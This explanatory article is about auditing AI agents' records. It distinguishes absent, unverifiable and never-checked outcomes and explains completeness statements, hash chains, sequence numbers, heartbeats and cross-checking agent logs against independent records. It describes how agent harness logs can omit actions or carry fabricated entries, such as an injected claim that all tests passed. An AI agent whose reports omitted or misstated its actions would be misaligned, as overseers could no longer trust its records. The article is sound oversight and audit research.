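# What "no record" means when auditing automated systems: absent, unverifiable and never-checked outcomes

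## Three meanings of "no record"

Auditors of automated systems work mostly from records. They take a rule, such as "a person approves every email the system sends outside the firm", and look for entries that show whether the system followed it. Sometimes they have no entry to cite and write "no record" in their working papers. The phrase can describe several different situations, and readers of the audit usually cannot tell which one applies.

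Suppose a law firm, an insurer and a charity each use an AI agent (a language model connected to software through which it can act) to send email. Each requires a person to approve external emails on an approval server before they go out. At each organization, an auditor is trying to determine whether a person approved one email from March before the agent sent it.

At the law firm, the auditor confirms that the server's log is complete for the relevant days, searches it and finds no approval for the email. The insurer's auditor checks the same kind of log and learns that a storage migration destroyed the hour in question. The charity's auditor spends the allotted week on other rules and never opens the approval log, so the approval column in the spreadsheet stays blank, and the report template prints blanks as "no record".

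All three audits now contain the same words. At the law firm, an email went out in breach of the firm's rule. Whether this happened at the insurer is currently unknown, and the charity may be able to find out by searching a log for a minute. The law firm's and the insurer's emails follow a teaching example about a document agent that Zhao (2026) constructed in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The charity's email is added here because the three verdicts in that example (supported, contradicted and undecidable) include no separate category for an email that nobody examined.

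### Events, records and writers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and measuring it against criteria. An auditor can sometimes watch a system at work, but records are often the only evidence of past events.

An *event* is something the system did in the world, such as sending an email or refusing an insurance claim, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, as in Scarfone and Souppaya's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), which defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset. The wider sense suits auditors better because they also need to refer to events that left no trace. A *record* is a stored entry stating that an event happened, and a *log* is an ordered collection of records. The *writer*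 is the person or component that creates a record and so determines its content. MITRE's *Terminology*, an archived draft vocabulary for event logs, uses "event producer" to mean nearly the same thing, but that term covers only tools, while a writer can also be a person, such as a manager who types "approved" into a ticket.

When a claims system refuses a payout, the log has an entry only if a developer placed a logging instruction at that point in the program, and the entry holds only the fields the developer chose. Records of the human side of the decision are often kept elsewhere. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, what settings it ran with and who approved the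 deployment. In many organisations that information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files, build logs and email threads. An auditor who searches only the build logs may report "no record" of an approval that is in someone's inbox. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and waivers in the same time-stamped trail as the technical events.

In an agent, the language model only produces text. Software called the *harness* carries out any requests in that text to use a tool, such as a mail program, returns the results to the model and usually writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the log's only writer in all of them. They used a language model to read the source code, and another vendor's model agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. So the only account of what an agent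 did often comes from the software under audit.

A *second writer* is a component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In Zhao's example, the second writer is the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through and which logs each delivery. Other tools can record actions as they happen. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes a signed record of the call and the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so delay is a weak reason for not keeping such a record. It counts as a second writer only if the audited party doesn't control it.

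Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

A log can also have integrity without being complete. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the records since the writer made them. *Completeness* means that every event of the stated kind in the stated period has a record. Zhao describes a signed agent log that passes verification and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account.

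### Six outcomes for one check

An auditor who asks about one item can end up in any of six positions.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Record found and in order | The record exists and meets the rule | A signed-in person approved this email before it left |
| Record found and out of order | The record exists and shows a breach | The approval names another recipient, or dates from an hour after sending |
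| Checked and absent | The auditor looked in a source shown to be complete for the period and kind of event, and the record is not there | The law firm |
| Unverifiable | Someone attempted the check, but the source had gone, or was unreachable, incomplete, untrustworthy or without the field needed to decide | The insurer |
| Never checked | No one examined the item, whether by choice of scope, by sampling, because of a filter or by oversight | The charity |
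| Not applicable | The rule does not cover the item, or the event that would have triggered the rule did not occur | The email went to a colleague inside the firm |

*Unknown* covers both unverifiable and never-checked outcomes. A cautious auditor never reports an unknown as a pass. Showing that a source is complete takes separate work, and without it the auditor would have to classify the law firm's result as unverifiable.

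Keeping the outcomes apart is useful because they call for different next steps. Checking the log settles a never-checked item. Once someone at the charity opens it, the email takes one of the other five labels, quite possibly "found and in order". The insurer cannot recover the missing hour by searching the surviving log again or with better software. Only another source can help, perhaps a backup or a copy of the approval in the approver's own mailbox.

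The same holds for a log that survives intact but lacks a field. Nian and colleagues prove a small result that if none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule depends on, nobody can tell from that log whether the rule was followed, however many events it holds. For example, a log of ten million emails with no column for the approver can't be used to check a rule that depends on who approved each email.

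If no other source turns up, the item stays unverifiable. Zhao recommends that the auditor still name the record that would have settled the matter, and report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from any verdict on the email.

The law firm's auditor doesn't need to search further, because the absence of a record is already a finding. The firm now has to explain the email and fix whatever allowed it to go out.

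A manager who receives 300 lines marked "no record" can't plan the follow-up from that label alone. Some lines may need a week of staff time, others a letter asking a vendor for backups, and a few may be breaches that should be reported today. Waiting makes the problem worse because a never-checked item becomes unverifiable when the retention period ends and the operator deletes the log.

Marking an email "not applicable" also requires evidence. The policy in Zhao's example covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses. The extra delivery on the gateway came from an account that a person may also have used. The policy applies only if the agent sent the email, and in that case the approval server has no matching record. Marking it "not applicable" without knowing who sent it would be a guess in the firm's favour, so the email is unverifiable until another record,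 such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

### A missing record and a missing event

No record of an approval survives for the insurer's email, but it would be wrong to report that nobody approved it. In Zhao's words, the "absence is in the record and may not be in the world". Someone may have approved the email as usual, and the migration may have destroyed the server's log entry.

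Records can also omit events when a system is working normally and its storage is intact. SWE-agent, a popular harness for programming agents, can handle only one tool call at a time. If the model puts several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and tells the model to try again with one, but the saved log shows neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. They noticed only because they kept a separate ledger outside the harness, since the saved records looked orderly and complete. By their checks, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nothing in a record showed whether it was one of them. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

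If a log shows no approval, the approval may never have happened or may not have been recorded. Nian and colleagues propose a measure of how many phases of an agent's run appear in the log, but concede that it cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest that explicit entries at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but leave it as an open problem.

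A record can also exist for an event that never happened. Accountants test for this separately from missing records, as Zhao notes. They check *occurrence*, which is whether the recorded events took place, and *completeness*, which is whether every event has a record.

How much this matters depends on the wording of the rule. Some rules require an event, such as approval by a person. Under these rules, a missing record is evidence against the firm, and its strength depends on how complete the log is. Other rules require a particular kind of record, and its absence is itself the breach. The policy in Zhao's example is close to the second kind, since it requires an approval issued through the authorization server and tied to the recipient and the attachment. The email that fails had a confirmation in the agent's chat window, logged under a user's account. Someone at the firm may well have wanted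 the email sent, and the verdict doesn't settle what the user intended. The email still violates the policy because a click in the chat window is not the approval the policy requires.

### When the absence is good news

When the outcome is "checked and absent", the item fails if the rule requires the missing thing and passes if the rule forbids it. For many rules, finding nothing is the desired result. For example, a security auditor who searches access logs for signs of an intruder and finds none also has "no record".

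A single rule can involve both kinds of absence. Nian and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids external network calls after access to a certain class of data unless a sanitising step precedes the call. The auditor first looks for external calls after the access. If there are none, the system passes. If there is one, the auditor looks for the sanitising step, and its absence is a violation. Because "no record" could mean either a pass or a violation in that audit, the report has to state what is missing and whether the rule required or prohibited it, for instance "no external call after the access" or "external call at 14:02 with no sanitising step before it".

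People also scrutinize an absence less when it is good news, because nobody has a reason to contest it. A search for intruders may come back empty only because it cannot detect them. An auditor can test this with a *known positive*, a case already known to be present, such as a break-in the auditor planted. If the search misses it, an empty result on the rest of the log is very weak evidence that there were no intruders.

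### Why reports merge the outcomes

Much of the merging comes from the layout of forms and from habits of phrasing. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's procedure for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government data, provides only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second covers both possible faults and cases where the assessor could not get enough information. This errs against the audited party, while a dashboard that subtracts only the failures errs in their favour. Microsoft's *compliance states*, documentation for a service that checks cloud resources against an organisation's rules, gives a formula for a compliance percentage that adds resources in the state "Unknown" to the compliant ones. In its example, one of 20 resources is non-compliant and the score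 is 95%. The score would still be 95% if ten of the other nineteen were unknown. The state arises only for rules that somebody has to attest by hand, and an older version of the page, Microsoft's *Azure Policy compliance states*, explained that it meant an attestation was still needed, so the check had yet to happen. Written summaries also merge the meanings. "We found no evidence that this email went out unapproved" is literally true at the insurer, where the evidence is gone, and at the charity, where nobody looked, but most readers will take it for a pass.

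## When an empty search proves that a record is absent

When an auditor searches an approval log for an email and finds nothing, reporting that the approval is absent requires assuming that the log would contain it if someone had approved the email. Database theorists have studied this assumption since the 1970s, because any program that answers questions from stored tables needs a policy for facts that the tables omit.

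### The closed-world assumption

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) describes the *closed-world assumption*, under which a program treats a fact as false if the database neither contains nor implies it. In Reiter's airline example, someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. This is reasonable because the airline lists all its flights.

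Under the *open-world assumption*, a program accepts only what the database implies and treats everything else as unknown. Reiter compares this with the closed-world assumption using a table of four teachers and three students. Teacher a teaches students A and B, teacher b teaches B, teacher c teaches C, and the table has no entry for teacher d. To find who does not teach B, a closed-world program takes the list of all teachers, removes those shown teaching B, and answers "c and d". An open-world program names nobody, because nothing in the table rules out that c or d teaches B. It could answer only if someone also entered the negative facts, and even this small table would need eight of them. Designers therefore store only the positive facts and treat missing entries as negative.

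Approval logs follow the same convention. Servers don't log approvals that did not happen, so an auditor who reads a gap as "nobody approved this" is making the closed-world assumption, usually without saying so. Reiter made clear that this assumption requires total knowledge of the subject. If the school did not know whether a teaches C and left that pair out of the table, a reader would take the unknown answer as a "no".

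The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a file contains a note that one of two partners approved a payment, without naming which. Nothing in the file proves that the first partner approved it, and nothing proves that the second did, so a closed-world program treats both claims as false, which contradicts the note. Reiter proved that this can't happen when no entry leaves open which of several positive facts is true. Ordinary logs meet that condition, but free-text notes may not.

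The search has to be thorough too. Under the rule in Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978), a program may infer that a statement is false only if every possible proof of it fails. If an auditor searches for only one spelling of a recipient's address, an empty result doesn't prove that the approval is absent, because the server may have stored another spelling.

### Completeness statements

In *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, Motro (1986) argued that the closed-world assumption is often unrealistic because people apply it to a whole database at once. A database of recorded music might list every recording on sale, but it could hardly list every composer who ever lived. Motro proposed storing statements that describe the parts of the database for which the assumption holds, such as "all recordings on the CBS label", so that a program can compare each query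 with them. If a search for Beethoven's Ninth on CBS finds nothing, the program can report with authority that no such recording exists in the part of the world the database describes. If the statements cover only French and German composers and the user asks for all operas, the answer is complete for French and German operas but may be incomplete for the rest.

Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, asked which questions still get complete answers when only part of each table is complete. A survey by Razniewski and Nutt (2014), *Databases under the Partial Closed-world Assumption*, gives the definitions now in use. It models an incomplete database as an *ideal* database, which holds every relevant fact about the world, paired with an *available* database, which holds the stored facts. The available database is a subset of the ideal one, so it may omit facts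 but contains no false ones. A *table completeness statement* asserts that the available version of a named table contains every entry in the ideal version that meets a stated condition. A question Q has a complete answer when Q(available) = Q(ideal).

A completeness statement for an approval log might read "this table contains every approval that the server issued from 1 to 31 March". It covers one kind of event and one period, so it doesn't cover approvals issued in February or withdrawals of approval, which the same server may log elsewhere. If no statement covers a table, *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) treats its completeness as unknown.

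*Identifying the Extent of Completeness of Query Answers over Partially Complete Databases* (Razniewski, Korn and colleagues, 2015) contains the nearest parallel to a log with a missing period. A network provider loads equipment warnings into a table every day. On Thursday the table is complete for the previous week and for Monday and Wednesday of the current one, but some of Tuesday's reports haven't arrived. A user can trust that the warnings listed for Monday are the only ones that occurred. Tuesday also has an entry, for an automatic restart. The restart did happen, but the table doesn't show whether it was the only warning that day. Finding some records from a period therefore doesn't prove that the period is complete.

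A database table does not show which records are missing from it. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (Razniewski, 2014) illustrates this with an invented story, prompted by work with the school department of the Italian province of Bolzano. An administrator checking the effect of a new way of teaching maths finds that the number of middle-school pupils with the top grade has dropped by 37%. Alarmed, she has her assistant phone several schools within days. They all report normal results, and the database administrator then explains that the data have not come in yet. She then begins to wonder whether data were also missing last year, when the database showed 80% fewer overweight pupils after a sports campaign. That result was welcome, and nobody had questioned it for a year.

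A completeness statement needs its own support, since anyone can write one. Razniewski, Korn and colleagues counted about 5,000 Wikipedia pages that describe a list as complete in words and about 500 that use a template to do so, and each claim rests on an editor's word. The administration in Razniewski's story has a better basis, because it can track which schools have submitted their data. Razniewski shows how to verify the completeness of data produced by a formal process from the state of that process.

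Auditors can therefore label a missing record "checked and absent" only if a justified completeness statement covers the region where the record would be. Otherwise, an empty search leaves the item unverifiable.

The log also has to be complete everywhere the record could appear. If a policy allows a person to approve emails in batches, the approval for an email sent on Friday may date from Monday. The auditor then needs a log that is complete for the whole period in which someone could have given the approval, not just for Friday.

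### What a claim must fix in advance

Zhao applies the same reasoning to statements that organisations make about their AI agents. "A person approves every external email" sounds testable, but it names no period, no version of the policy and no source of evidence. Under Zhao's definition, a claim is *auditable* when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
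- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

Auditors of automated systems can use the same check that accountants make before agreeing to examine someone else's statement. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, accountants ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Fixing the decision rule before reading the records also keeps the auditor and the operator from adjusting it to suit what they find.

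Zhao's teaching case replaces the firm's statement with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a *grant*, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email left. A grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf doesn't count. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

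The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's public statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. If "supported" appeared next to only the original sentence, readers would credit the firm with more than the auditor had checked, so the two versions need to appear together.

The case has three records, each written by a different system. The agent writes its own signed log, which the operator supplies. The firm's identity team exports the authorization server's log of grants, and the IT department exports the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

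The decision rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met the policy:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: evidence of coverage shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
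- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor names the record that is missing.

In Zhao's scheme, the condition attached to "contradicted" amounts to a table completeness statement, so an auditor can't infer a violation from an empty search without one.

### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves several results about what such a rule can and cannot conclude. The proofs assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record everything that passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

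The central lemma concerns two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose an auditor can read only an agent's log and must check the claim that every email the agent sent had a valid grant. In the first history, the agent sends only emails a and b, both with valid grants, so the claim is true. In the second, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log, so the claim is false. The log contains only a and b in both histories. A rule that returned "supported" would be wrong about the second history, and one that returned "contradicted" would be wrong about the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

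A rule that always returned "undecidable" would also be sound, but it would be useless. The lemma limits what an auditor can conclude from a given set of records, so concluding more requires better records. If a gateway outside the agent's control logs c, the auditor can tell the two histories apart. If the grant log is also complete and contains no grant for c, the verdict is "contradicted".

This last step uses Zhao's proposition that one exception is enough to refute the claim. The records show that the action happened, since independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no records. The grant log is complete, so it would contain any grant that covered the action, and it contains none. The claim is therefore false in every history that fits the records, whatever else the agent did that month.

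Three corollaries describe when records cannot support a claim. The first is about *coverage*. Suppose that in any history, the agent could have sent one more email without a grant and without changing any independent record. If the claim is already false, a verdict of "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the hidden email would make it false without changing the records, so the lemma applies. An auditor who has only the audited party's records is always in this position.

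The corollary on authorization uses the same construction. If the independent records do not show that a person approved a particular action, including its recipient and attachment, there is a twin history in which nobody approved it and the records are identical. This happens when only the agent's own interface recorded the approval, or when the independent record omits the recipient.

The remaining corollary covers signatures and *hash chains*, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits can be detected. If an agent sends an email without logging it, the signed entries don't change and all still verify. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

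### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao examines the March claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E. The records are constructed for teaching, and no agent was run to produce them.

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor could criticise that broad permission immediately, but could not decide whether the March claim is true, because a configuration does not record what the agent sent.

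**State B** adds the records for email tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant for it. According to the server's log, a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The email therefore met P-7. The auditor still can't decide the March claim, because they haven't yet matched every other delivery to a grant.

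State C concerns tx-23, the model for the law firm's email, and State D concerns tx-31, the model for the insurer's email. An auditor who searched the server's log for a grant would get the same empty result for both.

| | tx-23 (State C) | tx-31 (State D) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names no grant; has a confirmation from the chat window | Names no grant; lacks the identifier that links it to other logs |
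| Search of the server's log | No grant covers the email | No grant in what survives |
| State of the server's log | Complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant | A storage migration destroyed the log for that hour |
| Finding | Violates P-7 | Undecidable |

In every history that fits the records for tx-23, the server issued no valid grant. For tx-31, the surviving records would be the same whether the server issued a grant in the lost hour or never issued one, so reporting a violation would mean choosing between the two without evidence. The agent's failure to name a grant doesn't show which happened, because the log's writer may have left the field out.

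The lost hour matters only because the search found no matching grant in the surviving part of the server's log. If it had found an earlier grant for tx-31's recipient and attachment, approved by a signed-in person and still valid, the email would have met P-7, because a gap in a log does not weaken a record that someone has found.

The audit can still report tx-23, which left on 6 March, as a violation only if the missing hour falls outside the period when someone could have issued a grant for it. If the migration had destroyed an hour of records from 5 March, those records might have included a grant for tx-23, and the violation would become undecidable too. An auditor who learns of a gap should therefore recheck every finding of absence whose period includes it.

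The finding on tx-23 has another weakness because it relies on the agent's own log entry to show that the agent sent the email. The gateway proves only that the email went out. Zhao's model permits this reliance because it assumes that the audited party never invents an action. An operator has little motive to fabricate evidence of its own breach, but faulty software could still write a false entry. An auditor who relies on the entry should look for a record of the sender that the agent didn't write.

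**State E**, the extra email that the gateway logged but the agent's signed log omits, shows what happens without such a record. The server holds no matching grant, but the sender is unknown. The agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The email remains undecidable because the auditor cannot tell whether the policy applied. Tx-31 is also undecidable, because the auditor knows who sent that email but cannot tell whether a grant existed.

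On its own, tx-23 contradicts the March claim as a whole. Zhao did not test the method on a real system but suggests how someone could. A tester would start from complete records with known violations, delete fields, entries or a whole independent log, and then re-sign what remained. The scores would include correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of violation. Until someone runs such a test, nobody knows how often auditors using the method would agree or how long each check would take.

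### Refuting a claim and supporting it

A claim about all actions is easier to refute than to support. Take the claim that every email sent in March met the policy, when the gateway logged 400 deliveries that month. One proven violation makes the claim false, even if the auditor never opens the other 399 emails. If the auditor proves that 399 emails met the policy but has not resolved the last one, the claim is still undecidable. Even proving that all 400 met the policy doesn't establish the claim if other emails could have bypassed the gateway.

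Each verdict also requires a different log to be complete. To show that tx-23 had no grant, the auditor needs a complete log of grants, but the list of emails can have any number of gaps. To show that every email had a grant, the auditor needs a complete list of emails, but the grant log can have gaps as long as it still contains a grant for each email. An auditor with limited time can start with the log required for the verdict that the evidence seems likely to support.

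The program finds emails in breach by taking all the emails and removing those with grants, just as Reiter's example finds the teachers who don't teach B by taking all the teachers and removing those who do. An entry missing from the list of emails with grants creates a false breach, and an entry missing from the full list hides a real one.

The evidence needed to support or refute compliance changes when the policy forbids something. An agent complies with a rule such as "the agent never emails a journalist" if it sends no such email. To support a claim of compliance, an auditor needs a complete log of sent emails with identifiable recipients, but a single email to a journalist is enough to refute it.

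If an auditor can't support the whole claim, a smaller claim may still be provable. Razniewski and Nutt describe research on this for databases, where the answer for all pupils in level 5 may be incomplete while the answer for classes 5b and 5c is complete. Similarly, if coverage is good for the rest of March, an auditor could report that every email in scope outside the lost hour met the policy. An operator could abuse this by shrinking any claim until it excluded the awkward cases, so the report should keep the verdict on the original claim beside the verdict on the smaller one.

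### Testing the evidence before the audit

Before a system has produced any records, engineers can ask whether those records will be able to settle a question. ODRL is a language for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties in a form that software can process. In *ODRL*, their slides for the W3C's July 2026 workshop on the language in London, Champin and Wenning (2026) trace its spread from copyright labelling to the control of data use. In *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?*, a position paper for the workshop, Wang (2026) proposes a test of *compliance determinability*.

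The test has three parts: the set of possible histories H, the observation O that each history would leave for the checker, and the question Q. The checker groups all histories that leave the same observation. Q is determinable exactly when it has the same answer for all histories within each group. If a group contains both a compliant and a non-compliant history, those two form a counterexample pair, and no one who has only that evidence can be right about both.

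Wang gives the example of an agent using a dataset whose licence permits research, forbids redistribution, and requires attribution and the deletion of temporary files. The agent's final output probably doesn't show whether it complied, and a log of the decision to grant access may not show whether the agent deleted the files. For prohibitions, Wang warns that the lack of a violation record may not prove compliance. The evidence has to cover every action that could have involved a violation.

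The same test can be applied to a single email that needed an approval. The approval was either given or not, and the log is either intact or missing the relevant hour, so there are four possible histories.

| History | What the auditor sees if gaps are visible | What the auditor sees if gaps are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, log intact | An approval | An approval |
| Not approved, log intact | A complete log without an approval | No approval |
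| Approved, hour lost | A lost hour | No approval |
| Not approved, hour lost | A lost hour | No approval |

When gaps in the log are visible, only the "lost hour" group mixes an approved email with an unapproved one. If the gaps were invisible, "no approval" would cover three histories, including one in which someone approved the email, so the auditor could never prove a violation from this log, even for the months when it was intact. The verdicts on tx-23 and tx-31 differ only because the auditor has both the log's contents and evidence of whether the log was intact.

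Wang's criterion and Zhao's lemma share the idea that identical records cannot support different verdicts, but they apply at different stages. Wang's criterion applies to a whole record-keeping design. The design in the table fails it, even with visible gaps, because one group is mixed. Zhao's lemma applies to the records an auditor actually has, so tx-23 gets a verdict even though the design cannot guarantee one for every email. An engineer choosing what to log would want Wang's criterion, which also identifies the pair of histories that an extra record would have to separate. Wang describes a program that could do this for a finite model but reports no trial of one.

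The result also depends on which histories the engineer lists. If the engineer leaves out the history in which the server issues an approval but fails to log it, the program will pass a design that misleads auditors whenever this happens. Zhao's model excludes this history by assuming that independent writers record everything that passes through them. An auditor needs evidence from outside the model to determine whether a particular server can drop an entry.

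## How to test whether a log is complete

An approval server can drop a log entry and keep working, so an operator's assurance that nothing is missing is weak evidence. Tests for missing entries differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. Tests that use only material supplied by the log's writer can reveal that someone changed or removed an entry after the writer made it. An auditor needs evidence from another source to find out whether the writer recorded every event.

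### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different text with the same fingerprint. For a log of four emails, the chain works like this:

1. The writer stores entry 1 with a fingerprint, h1, computed from that entry.
2. The writer stores entry 2 with h2, computed from entry 2 and h1 together.
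3. The writer computes h3 from entry 3 and h2, and h4 from entry 4 and h3.

If someone later changes the recipient in entry 2, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h2 that differs from the stored one. If that person also replaces the stored h2, h3 no longer matches. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because h3 depends on h2.

Someone who alters an entry can recompute every fingerprint from that entry to the end, since the method is public. A *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint held by another party, guards against this. Digital signatures help against outsiders, who lack the key, but the key holder can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. Zhao therefore advises auditors to check signatures and chains against keys and a checkpoint held by another party. Even then, auditors can conclude only that tampering would show, not that the log is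 "tamper-proof".

Suppose the agent sends email 3 but the writer never logs it. The writer computes the next fingerprint from email 4 and h2, and every fingerprint in the log matches. The three entries contain no information about email 3, so no calculation on them can reveal that it is missing.

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain with a checkpoint held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed or deleted an entry in the middle and left the rest alone | Detected | Detected |
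| Someone cut off the newest entries | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers them |
| Someone changed an entry and recomputed the chain | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers the entry |
| The writer never recorded an event | Missed | Missed |
| The writer recorded an event that never happened | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows describe the 28 omissions and fabrications from the previous section that a hash chain failed to flag. Dai and colleagues produced them by making aider, a harness for programming agents, misreport while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a paragraph that the model did not write, stating that all the tests had passed.

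Auditors should also ask which fields each fingerprint covers. In the ledger that Dai and colleagues built for their own experiments, the fingerprint covers the writer, the sequence number, the kind of event and the content, but not the time. Anyone able to edit the ledger could change the recorded time of an approval from after an email to before it without breaking the chain. The database blocks such edits by everyone except its owner, and adding the time to the fingerprint would be a tiny change. Still, an auditor who saw only "chain verified" wouldn't know that the fingerprint didn't protect the times.

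### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

A *sequence number* is a counter that rises by one with each entry. If a log runs 411, 412, 414, the auditor knows to ask about 413. The gap may be harmless, since some databases skip a number when a write fails halfway.

Whether a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering depends on when the system assigns the numbers. If the logging program numbers entries as it saves them, an event that never reaches the program gets no number and leaves no gap. If the mail program instead assigns the number when it receives a request to send, a lost entry does leave a gap. For the same reason, businesses number their cheques and invoices before using them. SWE-agent, the harness that drops some of the model's replies, could have made those omissions visible by numbering each reply on arrival and saving the number.

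Sequence numbers can't show whether entries are missing from the end of a log. A log that stops at 414 looks the same whether or not entry 415 ever existed, unless another party knows how far the counter got. Restarts cause a similar problem if the counter goes back to 1, because the auditor can't tell how many entries preceded the restart.

A *heartbeat* is an entry that the writer makes at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened, such as "approval log running, 10:05". Without heartbeats, an hour with no events looks the same in the log as an hour when the logger was broken. If a server normally writes a heartbeat every minute and the log has none between 14:00 and 15:00, the auditor knows that the writer stopped or its entries were lost. Any finding of absence that depends on that hour is then unverifiable.

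An outage shorter than the interval between heartbeats can go undetected. A more serious weakness is that heartbeats show only that the writer was running. For example, a server might log approvals from its web page but not from its phone app because the developer forgot to add the logging instruction there. The log would be incomplete even though no heartbeat was missing. Adding a running total helps, such as "10:05, 412 approvals issued so far". The total should come from the component that issues approvals, because a total taken from the log would omit the same events.

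### Empty digests and signed denials

AWS CloudTrail records requests to Amazon's cloud services from a customer's account. If the customer turns on validation, CloudTrail also issues a signed *digest file* every hour. The digest lists the log files CloudTrail delivered that hour, with their fingerprints, and links back to the previous digest. If there was no activity that hour, CloudTrail still issues a digest, but it lists no files.

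An auditor who finds no CloudTrail log file for 3 a.m. can check the digest for that hour to learn why. An empty digest is Amazon's signed statement that CloudTrail delivered no log files. If the digest names a file that is no longer in storage, someone has moved or deleted it. If the digest is missing, validation may have been off or someone may have removed the digest, and the hour is unverifiable.

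The digests cover only what the customer set CloudTrail to record. By default, CloudTrail doesn't log reads of stored files. An auditor could therefore find an unbroken series of digests and no read entries even if the agent had read thousands of files.

The internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has a related problem. Its servers constantly receive queries for names that don't exist, and an attacker could forge the answer "no such name" to make a real site unreachable. An operator can't sign a denial for every nonexistent name in advance because there are too many.

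DNSSEC, the security extension to the Domain Name System, makes it possible to prove that a name doesn't exist by signing the gaps between names. The operator sorts the existing names and signs statements such as "the next name after alpha.example is delta.example". Someone who asks about beta.example receives that statement, which shows that the name doesn't exist because it would fall between those two. The last name points back to the first, so nobody can remove names from the end of the list undetected. The signatures also expire, which limits how long an attacker can reuse an old denial after the operator has added a name.

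An approval server could do the same with email identifiers. If it signed the statement "no approvals between tx-22 and tx-24", the auditor would have positive evidence that the server's list contained no approval for tx-23. The firm also couldn't produce one later without contradicting its own server's signed statement.

A signed denial confirms that a list has no other entries in one interval, but not that the list itself is complete. If the server approved tx-23 but failed to add the approval to its list, it would sign the same denial. The owner of a domain can also leave a working machine out of the directory and sign the shortened version. Digests and signed denials therefore protect a log from loss and interference after it is written, and they let an auditor verify that an entry is absent, but they can't reveal that the writer missed an event.

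### Comparing the log with a second record

To find events missing from an agent's log, an auditor needs a second record kept by a separate system, such as a mail gateway that logs every delivery. The auditor compares the two records for the same period, checking each for entries missing from the other. If a delivery is missing from the agent's log, the log may be incomplete, or another sender may have used the same account. An entry in the agent's log with no matching delivery suggests that the email was never sent.

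The auditor has to match individual entries, not just compare totals. If the gateway and the agent's log each list 400 emails, the log may still omit one real email and include one that never went out. Matching requires details that both records contain, such as the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A *correlation identifier*, a label that every system copies into its own entry for the same action, makes this much easier. Current guidance doesn't always require enough detail. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on the identity of AI agents sets seven minimum audit fields. One is the action requested, but the standard doesn't require details such as the recipient.

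Dai and colleagues built a second logging system for programming agents. Every harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so they recorded both. A relay between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and a monitor on the computer logged every program that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness.

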